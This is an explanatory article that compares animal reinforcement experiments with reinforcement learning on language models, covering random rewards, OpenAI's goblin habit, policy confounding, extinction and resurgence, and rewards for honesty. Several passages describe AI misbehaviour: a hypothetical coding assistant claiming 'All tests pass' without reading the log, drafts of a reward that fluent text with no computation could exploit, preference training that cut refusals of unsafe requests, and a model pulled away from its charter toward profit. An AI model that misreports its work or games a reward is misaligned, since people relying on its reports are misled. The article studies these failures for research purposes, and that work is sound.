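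Another bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left. Over many hours this grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly ceased. The hop came back when feeding resumed. Skinner withheld food until the hop faded again, then restarted the feeding. This time the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. This is what we would expect if food strengthens whatever the bird happens to be doing.

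Skinner admitted that the coincidences were not pure chance. Pigeons tend to do similar things at a given time after eating, so feeding them every 15 seconds in effect rewards the few things they commonly do 15 seconds after a meal. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner's report omits the number of sessions, how he identified responses, and how closely each response coincided with food.

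### The same movements in every bird

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. They recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as circling or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening.

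Skinner's account does not easily explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed this behaviour most often. On Skinner's account, it should have become their ritual. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so food could not have rewarded a peck before the switch.

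Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested the role of accidents more directly, with four birds in each experiment and food every 15 seconds. Their birds rarely pecked, but nearly all of them stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. The researchers then tried to change this behaviour:

| What the researchers did | What accidental reward predicts | What the birds did |
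|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn, then started the clock | The trained movement persists, because food often follows it | The trained movement faded and the wall movements took over |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | A different ritual may appear | The same wall movements returned |
| Gave food for staying near the hopper | The wall movements increase | They showed no consistent increase |
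| Withheld food for staying near the hopper | The wall movements never take hold | All four birds began them anyway, and three later reduced them |

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding draws out movements that pigeons already use to look for food. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. The separate rituals Skinner described in his pigeons may have been parts of one common pattern.

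These experiments make it unlikely that accidents created the rituals, but reward may still have had some effect. Withholding food reduced the wall movements in most birds, and the birds trained to turn moved around more afterwards than the ones trained to peck. It seems that pigeons are naturally inclined to make a few particular movements, and that reward has a limited influence on which of them they perform.

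### What random rewards do to a model

Copying Skinner's experiment exactly would teach a model nothing under GRPO, because every attempt would earn the same reward. Luck can only have an effect if rewards differ between attempts, as they would if a program flipped a coin for each one. The phrase "I double-checked this" might then appear in the only rewarded attempt out of four and get an advantage of +0.75, but in the next group it might appear in an unrewarded attempt.

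These pushes cancel on average. In the simple model of closing messages, the average push on a message's score was p(r − V). With coin-flip rewards, every message has the same average reward r, so r equals the overall average V and the average push is zero. A single run can still drift some distance by chance, but other runs should drift in other directions, and there is no obvious reason for any of them to improve at the task.

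Some models improve even when their rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. One of its habits, reasoning in code without running it, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

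Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO. Common versions of GRPO update the model several times on each batch of attempts, and stop pushing a token's probability up or down once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 before the push stops. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise, but it still stops the downward push at 0.72. As a result, random pushes up and down no longer cancel, and whatever was already common tends to become more common.

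Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternatives and considers the question open. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such training leads Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. The second alternative is that clipping is too weak to matter and stronger models benefit more from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

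These explanations all resemble the later reading of the pigeon experiments because, in each one, the reward sets off a change whose direction depends on the learner. They differ over whether the model already had a useful style, stored answers or general ability.

### Same attempts, different learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the learner from its attempts. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, and had each write attempts at newly generated arithmetic problems. They assigned random rewards to the attempts and trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination:

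| Attempts written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both versions trained on the same text with the same coin flips, but the later version gained more from each set, so the difference must lie in the learner. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were newly generated.

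The prompt also affected which behaviour the training drew out, much as the position of the hopper affected the pigeons' movements. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. When they trained one model this way with random rewards, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy never rose above 23%.

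Chance still strongly affected the results. When the later version trained on its own fresh attempts, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but the gain came mainly from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from midtraining, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. A model's tendencies seem to determine which habits can become more common in training, and chance helps decide whether they do in a particular run.

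Training with informative rewards also tends to build on existing habits. Reasoning models, for example, often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. Reinforcement learning rarely produced the habit in models that lacked it, although many people credit it with doing so. Across 18 runs that started from such models, accuracy on mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17. OLMo-3 acquired the word in midtraining, when its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to nearly 13.

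A prior tendency does not always grow in training, though. A different reinforcement learning recipe left the frequency of "wait" in OLMo-3 roughly unchanged, and Kou and colleagues' recipe erased the habit from a model that had acquired it in fine-tuning. The tendency can also be hard to see beforehand. In the one exception among the 18 runs, the starting model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about 126 times as often.

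### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented unwanted habit in a widely used model had a different cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

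Mentions of the creatures didn't look alarming at first, but they became much more common with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The outputs with those words may also have been more playful in other ways, which could partly explain their higher scores.

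The company applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. As creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This would be expected if training raised a score that both settings share. Adding a constant δ to the logit of a rare word multiplies its probability by about e^δ, whatever the probability was before. Raising the logit by 1.1 would roughly triple a rate of 1 in 100 under the Nerdy prompt and a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere.

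The habit also spread through the training data. OpenAI reused some of the models' rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so answers that had earned a high reward in one setting became demonstrations in others. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

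OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention them. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice and allowed creatures only where they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

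Answers that mentioned goblins tended to score higher under the Nerdy reward, so the model had learned what the reward favoured, and the mistake was in the reward. This differs from superstition in Skinner's sense, because his pigeons would have received just as much food if they had done nothing. The reward no longer applied outside the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread there through shared weights and reused examples, so a run of lucky coincidences isn't needed to explain it.

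### Habits that the model's own routine creates

A bad habit can also form when the judge is accurate. Suppose the coding assistant has learned to keep working until the tests pass and only then write its closing message. Every closing message in training now follows a successful test run, so the assistant can write "All tests pass" at the end of each session without reading the log, and the judge rightly rewards it. Then a user sets a time limit, the session ends with two tests failing, and the assistant still writes "All tests pass".

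In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use the term policy confounding for cases where a learner's own behaviour creates a correlation in its experience and the learner comes to rely on it. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one. A trained agent always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, so its location reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal.

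Their definition compares what the learner observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the learner takes into account, which in the maze is its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows when the learner gets there by its usual route. On the right, "do" means that someone puts it there, whatever happened before. A trained agent that arrives at the green goal always earns 1. An agent placed there earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal, for an average of 0 if the two signals are equally common.

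Suau and colleagues found that on-policy training was the most prone to habits that nobody meant to reward. They trained agents with PPO, an on-policy method, in three small grid worlds. Performance in altered versions of these worlds rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on one route. DQN, an off-policy method, kept performing well because it also learned from old attempts that had taken other routes. In the maze, this worked when DQN stored 100,000 past steps but not when it stored 10,000. Learning from old attempts may therefore protect against this kind of habit, even though it makes forgetting worse in language models.

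Adding variety to training helped in some cases. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze, but random noise wasn't enough in a world where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage function also helps. Consider all the combinations of situation and action that the network treats as alike. Let P be the share that one combination makes up, Q its value and Q̃ the average value of the rest. The baseline is PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, so the advantage is

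Q − [PQ + (1 − P)Q̃] = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

More routine combinations get smaller updates, so the rare cases that could break the false correlation have more influence. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages handled unfamiliar routes, while agents trained with raw values did not. The protection is incomplete, since PPO normally uses advantages too and still failed in the earlier study. GRPO may get less protection because its baseline comes from attempts at one prompt, not from all the situations the model treats as alike.

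Grid worlds can't show how often this happens in language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a related failure, in which language model agents learned to call a tool in response to a cue unrelated to whether they needed the tool.

### Finding the cause of a habit

A developer who wants to know where "I double-checked this" came from can run three tests. Luck, a biased judge and a prior tendency predict different results:

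| Cause | Repeat the training with new random samples | Add the phrase to an otherwise identical message and score it again | Train a copy with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Different runs acquire different habits | Same score | Any habits differ between runs |
| Biased judge | The phrase comes back | Higher score | The phrase doesn't systematically spread |
| Prior tendency | The phrase usually comes back | Same score | The phrase may spread anyway |

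Repeating the training lets us reason as Timberlake and Lucas did from the similarity of their birds. If ten phrases were equally likely to catch on by luck, the chance that three runs would all settle on the same one is 1 in 100. Luck is most likely to matter when several phrases accompany equally good messages, because a small early lead can then grow. Agreement between runs makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a biased judge or a tendency the model already had.

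Rescoring edited messages takes fewer resources than the other tests and checks the judge most directly. It improves on OpenAI's comparison because the two messages differ only in the phrase. Developers can also test a reward before training begins. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three flaws found by trying to exploit its own draft reward. One of them let fluent text that contained no computation earn full marks.

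The same study compared a training run with random rewards to other runs with the same data and number of steps. This comparison helps detect tendencies the model already had, but a single run could be misleading, given how much Mao and colleagues' results varied. The developer should also count how often the starting model writes the phrase, as Kou and colleagues did with "wait".

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, offers a stricter version of the comparison, borrowed from animal research. Two identical copies of a small Qwen model played a game in which they answered A or B twice. The first copy earned a reward 90% of the time if it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Using identical copies avoids a weakness of such experiments with animals,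 which is that no two animals are alike.

Both copies had learned to answer B and then A before the game began. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave that response in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins gave it in only 634. The twins mostly abandoned it even though they received thousands of rewards, many of them right after giving it. Starting with B carried a small penalty for both copies, and the twins' most common response became A and then A, which avoided the penalty. In this experiment, a small penalty that depended on the answer outweighed a great many rewards that didn't. Accidental reinforcement of the kind Skinner described therefore seems a weak explanation for habits in models trained this way, although a two-answer game is far simpler than writing a message.

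None of the three tests in the table would reliably expose policy confounding, because the judge is right in every ordinary session and the habit may return in every run. To expose it, the developer has to break the assistant's routine, for example by ending sessions early or by handing it another model's unfinished work. If the assistant still writes "I double-checked this" when it had no chance to check anything, it is relying on its usual routine rather than on what happened in the session.

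## What happens when a rewarded habit stops being rewarded?

Each time a trainer raises the criterion, some behaviour that used to earn food no longer does. A dog that has learned to take a Frisbee from a hand at nose height gets nothing for it once the trainer requires a jump. The old behaviour then undergoes extinction, so shaping also produces the side effects of extinction.

The dog may grab at the low disc harder or more often than before, which psychologists call an extinction burst. It may also start pawing, barking or jumping, and trainers who use shaping rely on this extra variability to get the next approximation of the behaviour they want. It may snap at the trainer, which is called extinction-induced aggression. If jumping is rewarded for a while and then stops being rewarded too, the dog may go back to grabbing at nose height, which is called resurgence.

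### How common are bursts?

Bursts are less common than their reputation suggests. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) analysed 113 sets of data on extinction and found a burst in 24% of them. The rate was 36% when therapists used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with another treatment, such as rewarding an alternative behaviour. Shaping resembles the combined treatments, because better attempts still earn food. But therapists may have used extinction alone on different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added treatment prevented bursts.

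Extinction can also lead to aggression. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that extinction alone led to bursts of self-injury in 43% of treatments and to aggression in 29%. Adding other procedures cut both rates by more than half. Therapists can also use the extra variability. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which extinction led people to try new responses, and the therapists picked one to reward in place of the problem behaviour.

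How much the learner wants the reward also matters. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had adults with disabilities do a simple task, usually rolling a die, for snacks or music, and then stopped the rewards. Bursts occurred in 19 of the 33 participants who had received very little of the reward beforehand, but in only 7 of the 36 who had just had nearly as much as they wanted. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 90 adults and measured how hard each person would work for the reward. Even with this information, the study's models explained less than 30% of the variation in how people responded when the rewards stopped.

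Whether researchers find a burst can depend on how they measure it. In *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* (Alessandri and Lattal, 2025), 15 students pressed a sensor with one thumb for points worth a cent each. A press earned points only if its force fell within a set range, based on the student's strength. Five students had a high range throughout, five had a low one, and five moved from the high range to the low one in stages. Then the points stopped for five minutes.

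Students generally produced higher peaks of force in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them. But only five of the 15 ever exceeded their highest peak from nearly all of training, and Alessandri and Lattal found no systematic burst. The force did become more variable, and they suggest that the higher peaks may just be part of that variability.

Unlike the rest, the students whose range had moved down made many more light presses when the points stopped. During training, a missing point had meant to press less hard, and they seem to have applied the same rule. With five students in each group, this is only suggestive, but it would mean that earlier steps in shaping influence what a learner tries when the reward next disappears.

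### When the replacement stops paying

A child who has learned to ask for a tablet instead of hitting may start hitting again when the battery runs out. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* gives a dead battery as an example of how this kind of treatment can fail outside the clinic.

Briggs and colleagues looked for resurgence in the records of 20 people aged 2 to 19, most of them with intellectual disabilities. Therapists had stopped rewarding these people's destructive behaviour and taught them to ask for what they wanted. Because no parent can always respond at once, the therapists then lengthened, in steps, the periods in which asking didn't work. Destructive behaviour resurged in 19 of 25 treatments and at 47 of 111 steps. At eight of those steps it exceeded its average level before treatment, but it always declined again.

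The counting method may make resurgence look more common than it is. Briggs and colleagues compared up to three sessions after each step with up to five before it, and counted resurgence if the highest rate came after the step. With all eight sessions, no ties and no real change, that would happen by chance three times in eight (37.5%), close to the 42% they observed. The true chance figure is lower because sessions with no destructive behaviour tie. The size of the increases is better evidence of resurgence. Where behaviour resurged, its peak rose on average from 13% to 66% of the rate before treatment, though leaving out the steps without resurgence inflates that average.

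Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) made a better comparison in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*. Their 80 students played a computer game in which they shot down planes by clicking a key on the screen. After 12 trials, that key stopped working and a second key worked instead. In the final test, the second key stopped working too for one group. Another group took the test after a 48-hour delay, with the second key still working. This tested for spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished behaviour after time away. A third group had both the delay and the loss of the second key, and a fourth had neither.

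Clicking on the first key returned after either change, and most after both. The group with both changes averaged 19.7 clicks a minute on that key, close to the combined total of 21.6 for the groups with one change each. On the first test trial, only the group with both changes clicked the first key reliably more than the group with neither. The separate effects became clear only when the researchers averaged all four trials. The usual explanation is that the old learning survives extinction, and the learner learns to hold the response back under particular conditions. When those conditions change, the response returns.

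Interrupting the reward for the replacement behaviour during training may reduce later resurgence of the old one. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* adds to several studies in which researchers switched that reward on and off between sessions while never rewarding the old behaviour. Rats trained this way later showed less resurgence than rats whose replacement behaviour had always been rewarded.

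### Why a model doesn't simply stop

Skinner's pigeon stopped hopping because it had hopped thousands of times without getting food. A deployed model with fixed weights learns nothing from going unrewarded, so it can repeat a habit indefinitely. It may change course within a session, as the small models in the locked-chest puzzle did when they picked up the hammer after the key failed, but the next session starts from the same weights. Stored weights also don't change as time passes, so a model has no counterpart to the spontaneous recovery that comes with time.

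Withholding reward can also fail during training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so if all four attempts in a group are vague hints with the same reward, their advantages stay at zero even if the developer cuts that reward from 0.4 to 0 or −1. Hints become less likely only when a different kind of attempt in the group scores better. A method that doesn't subtract the group's mean could penalise all four hints.

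This insensitivity is sometimes useful. After partial credit ended in the robot-factory experiment, the model failed almost every time for hundreds of steps before it learned to solve the puzzles. An animal might well have given up by then. The model probably kept its partial skills because groups of attempts without a success didn't change it, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The result is different when training penalises movement away from a reference model. If every message earns the same reward, policies differ only in their penalty, so the best policy is the reference model itself. For the coding assistant, the reference model makes false claims in 90% of its messages, so a developer who stops rewarding hints before any full reports appear could see the false claims come back. This would look like resurgence, but the cause would be the penalty, which the developer can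 weaken or remove.

### Where the probability goes

When a penalty makes one output less likely, other outputs have to become more likely. Give each output its own logit z, as before, and let a penalty on output j push down log pⱼ. An update of size η then changes the logits by

Δzⱼ = −η(1 − pⱼ) and Δzᵢ = +ηpᵢ for every other output i.

Every other output's increase is proportional to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows how a single update with η = 1 affects the coding assistant's three messages. The last row shows a reward of the same strength, which reverses the signs.

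| Update | False claim | Vague hint | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Penalise the hint | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Penalise the false claim | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Reward the full report | 77.0% | 17.3% | 5.7% |

Penalising the hint makes the false claim more common and the full report less than half as common, although nobody penalises the report. Penalising the false claim makes it less common, but nearly all of the probability it loses goes to the hint. Rewarding the full report works far better than either penalty, as long as the assistant writes one or the developer supplies it.

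Ren and Sutherland named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning methods, including GRPO, often use updates that push probabilities down. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect using only a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, so the effect isn't specific to language models. As a remedy, the paper proposes smaller updates when the penalised output is already unlikely.

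On-policy training offers some protection, because a model seldom writes its rare outputs and so is seldom penalised for them. On average, the logit changes above are multiplied by pⱼ. But a long failed attempt usually contains a few improbable tokens, and a score shared across the whole attempt penalises those too. *SPS* (2026) reports that penalising a token with negligible probability barely affects that token and makes the most likely token even more dominant. The study tracked how many problems a model could solve in 128 tries during GRPO training and found an apparent limit to the model's exploration.

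### Training for "No" and getting "Yes"

Penalties can also push a model toward the opposite of what the developer wanted. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as the gap

log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)

widens, which can happen while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response drops from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 20% to 2%, the ratio between them improves from 2 to 10. But 38 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses.

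In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. They trained small models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

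Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The model has one list of numbers for each word and another for the text so far. To get a word's logit, it multiplies that word's list by the text's list item by item and adds up the products. DPO shifts the text's list in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list.

Suppose each word has two numbers, for how strongly it agrees and how common it is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), because the disagreement they share cancels out and only commonness remains. A step of size 1 in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 1, leaves "Never" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1.5.

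The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they added up the model's internal representations at each position in a response. Calling the sum a for the preferred response and b for the rejected one, they scored each pair by

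⟨a, b⟩ − ‖a‖²,

where ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products, and ‖a‖² does the same for a with itself. If a is (3, 1), a similar b of (3, 0) gives 9 − 10 = −1, and a dissimilar b of (0, 3) gives 3 − 10 = −7. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

This problem affects shaping with preference pairs because neighbouring steps in shaping are similar by design. A full report and a vague hint, for example, both admit that something is wrong. If training cancels out that shared admission, it may strengthen only the differences between them, such as confidence or detail, which a false claim can also have. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can move probability to a response outside the pair, particularly one that was already likely. For the coding assistant, that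 response is the false claim. Pairing full reports with false claims should be safer than pairing them with hints.

### Penalties over a whole training run

Most real training is more complex than an update that only penalises, because it rewards some outputs while penalising others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They collected the responses a model gave at the end of training, then measured whether the penalties at each earlier stage made those responses more or less likely.

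When training consisted only of penalties, they steadily pushed the model toward its final responses. In DPO, most of the steering on prompts like those in training came from the rewarded responses. On a different set of prompts, the penalties at first pushed the model away from its final responses and later toward them. In GRPO and the related method PPO, the penalties had no stable direction and partly counteracted the rewards. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the model exploring, because it slows the shift toward whichever response currently has the highest reward.

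These results make the squeezing effect a poor guide to a complete GRPO run, even if it correctly describes a single update. They don't prove that the penalties caused more exploration, because the researchers measured only the responses the model gave. But when the researchers used these findings to vary the strength of penalties during training, performance improved in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

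The logit equations help explain how penalties can both preserve and destroy variety. Penalising a dominant output spreads its probability over the alternatives, whereas penalising a rare one makes the dominant output even more likely. A developer should therefore penalise the coding assistant's false claims while they are common, but not penalise the hints until full reports are common enough to replace them.

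None of this is an extinction burst, in which a habit surges temporarily after its reward ends. Wang and colleagues and Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept the same training objective throughout, so their experiments can't show whether such a surge happens. The average GRPO update gives no reason to expect one, because a habit that is no longer rewarded has a zero or negative advantage. But many training programs carry part of each update into the next, so a habit could keep rising for a few steps after its reward stops. False claims could also rise when a developer starts penalising hints, as in the table, but unlike a burst, that rise needn't fade by itself. To test for a burst, a developer could remove the reward for an established habit in one copy of a model, keep the reward in another, and count how often the habit occurs in each after every update.

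### Can a suppressed habit return?

Like Bernal-Gamboa's students, models can retain a behavior after they stop showing it. The model that learned to refuse questions about former capitals retained most of the answers.

Further training can bring a suppressed behaviour back. In the experiment with policies for different years, the 2026 policy recovered once the reward favoured it. Qwen3-8B regained most of its lost ability to follow instructions when its original version became its teacher. Training can undo good conduct just as easily, and a few contrary examples switched the shipping model from following its charter to pursuing profit. These experiments differ too much to show how thoroughly a developer must suppress a habit to keep it from returning.

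The simple model of logits suggests that the answer depends on the kind of training that comes later. Suppose the coding assistant can write only a false claim or a full report, and later training favours the false claim. The table shows how long it takes, in arbitrary units, for false claims to reach half of all messages:

| Share of false claims at the start | SFT on examples of false claims | Reinforcement learning that rewards false claims |
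|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 506 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.4 | about 500,000 |

SFT pushes the model toward the false claim at nearly full strength however rare the claim is, so making it a thousand times rarer less than doubles the time it takes to return. Reinforcement learning can reward a false claim only after the assistant makes one, so the same change multiplies the time by about a thousand. Real networks share weights between messages, which could make the claim return faster or slower.

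Penalising false claims until they almost disappear may therefore protect the assistant well against later reinforcement learning, but poorly against fine-tuning on bad examples. A developer who reuses the assistant's rollouts for SFT should first compare the claims in them with the test logs, even in rollouts whose code earned full marks.

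## Does training on near-misses make models better aligned?

A direct test would start with several copies of a model that rarely admits failure. Researchers would give some copies partial credit for vague admissions, raising the standard in steps, and reward the others only for a full report. After equal training, they would compare the copies' honesty in new situations. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on honesty or on admitting failure. There is no obvious one on refusing harmful requests either, though one could exist in so large a literature.

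Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, came closest to testing this by changing how well honesty was rewarded partway through training. They gave small language models logic puzzles made of facts and rules and asked whether a given conclusion followed. A model could say that it did, without proof, and earn a reward of b, or say that it didn't, list everything that did follow, and earn r if a program confirmed the list. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the unproved claim is a bluff that always earns b, while the honest answer earns r only if the list is right, which happens with probability p.

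If k of the n attempts in a group are bluffs, the group's average reward is about [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. The expected advantage of an honest attempt is then

pr − [kb + (n − k)pr]/n = (k/n)(pr − b),

so these groups favour honesty when pr/b is above 1. The coding assistant's choice between a safe hint and a risky attempt at a full report follows the same rule.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, bug-finding and school mathematics. Every run with a starting ratio above 1 ended with honesty above 20%. When the ratio started slightly below 1, honesty could fall and then recover, because practice made the honest answers more accurate. Four runs at a ratio of 0.95 recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In four matching runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate, and honesty collapsed in all of them.

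Starting with a more generous reward also helped. On harder puzzles, a model trained with the harsher reward from a starting ratio of 0.92 ended 20–47% honest across three runs. Another copy first trained for 200 steps with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77 and so the ratio to 1.07. It then trained with the same harsher reward and ended 78–82% honest across three runs.

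The result supports rewarding honesty highly at first and less later, but it doesn't support rewarding near-misses. The first stage gave no reward for half-honest answers and only stopped rewarding bluffs. The second copy also had 200 extra steps of training, and its three runs all started from the same trained model.

Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem. In the bug-finding task, the honest answer to a faulty program was "buggy", with an input that made it fail. At a ratio of 3, two models recognised correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training. A coding assistant that is rewarded too heavily for reporting failures could start to report failures that didn't happen.

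### When the halfway answer takes over

Researchers have tested partial credit for "I don't know" much more than partial credit for vague admissions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. In a group with three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the mean is −0.75, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.75. Early in training, many groups contain no right answer. Every one of these that mixes wrong answers with "I don't know" pushes the model toward giving up.

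Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap". In one of their runs, the model quickly reached the point of answering "I don't know" to everything. To avoid the trap, they rewarded "I don't know" only when no attempt in the group was right, and penalised it otherwise. They also added a first stage in which half of the questions rewarded only right answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions:

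| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| New rule from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Half the questions reward only right answers, then new rule | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| All questions reward only right answers, then new rule | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The mixed first stage gave the best balance by the researchers' measure. In the last row, the first stage eliminated "I don't know" answers completely, so the second stage had none to reward. A developer who trains the coding assistant first only to pass tests, and later to be candid, could run into the same problem.

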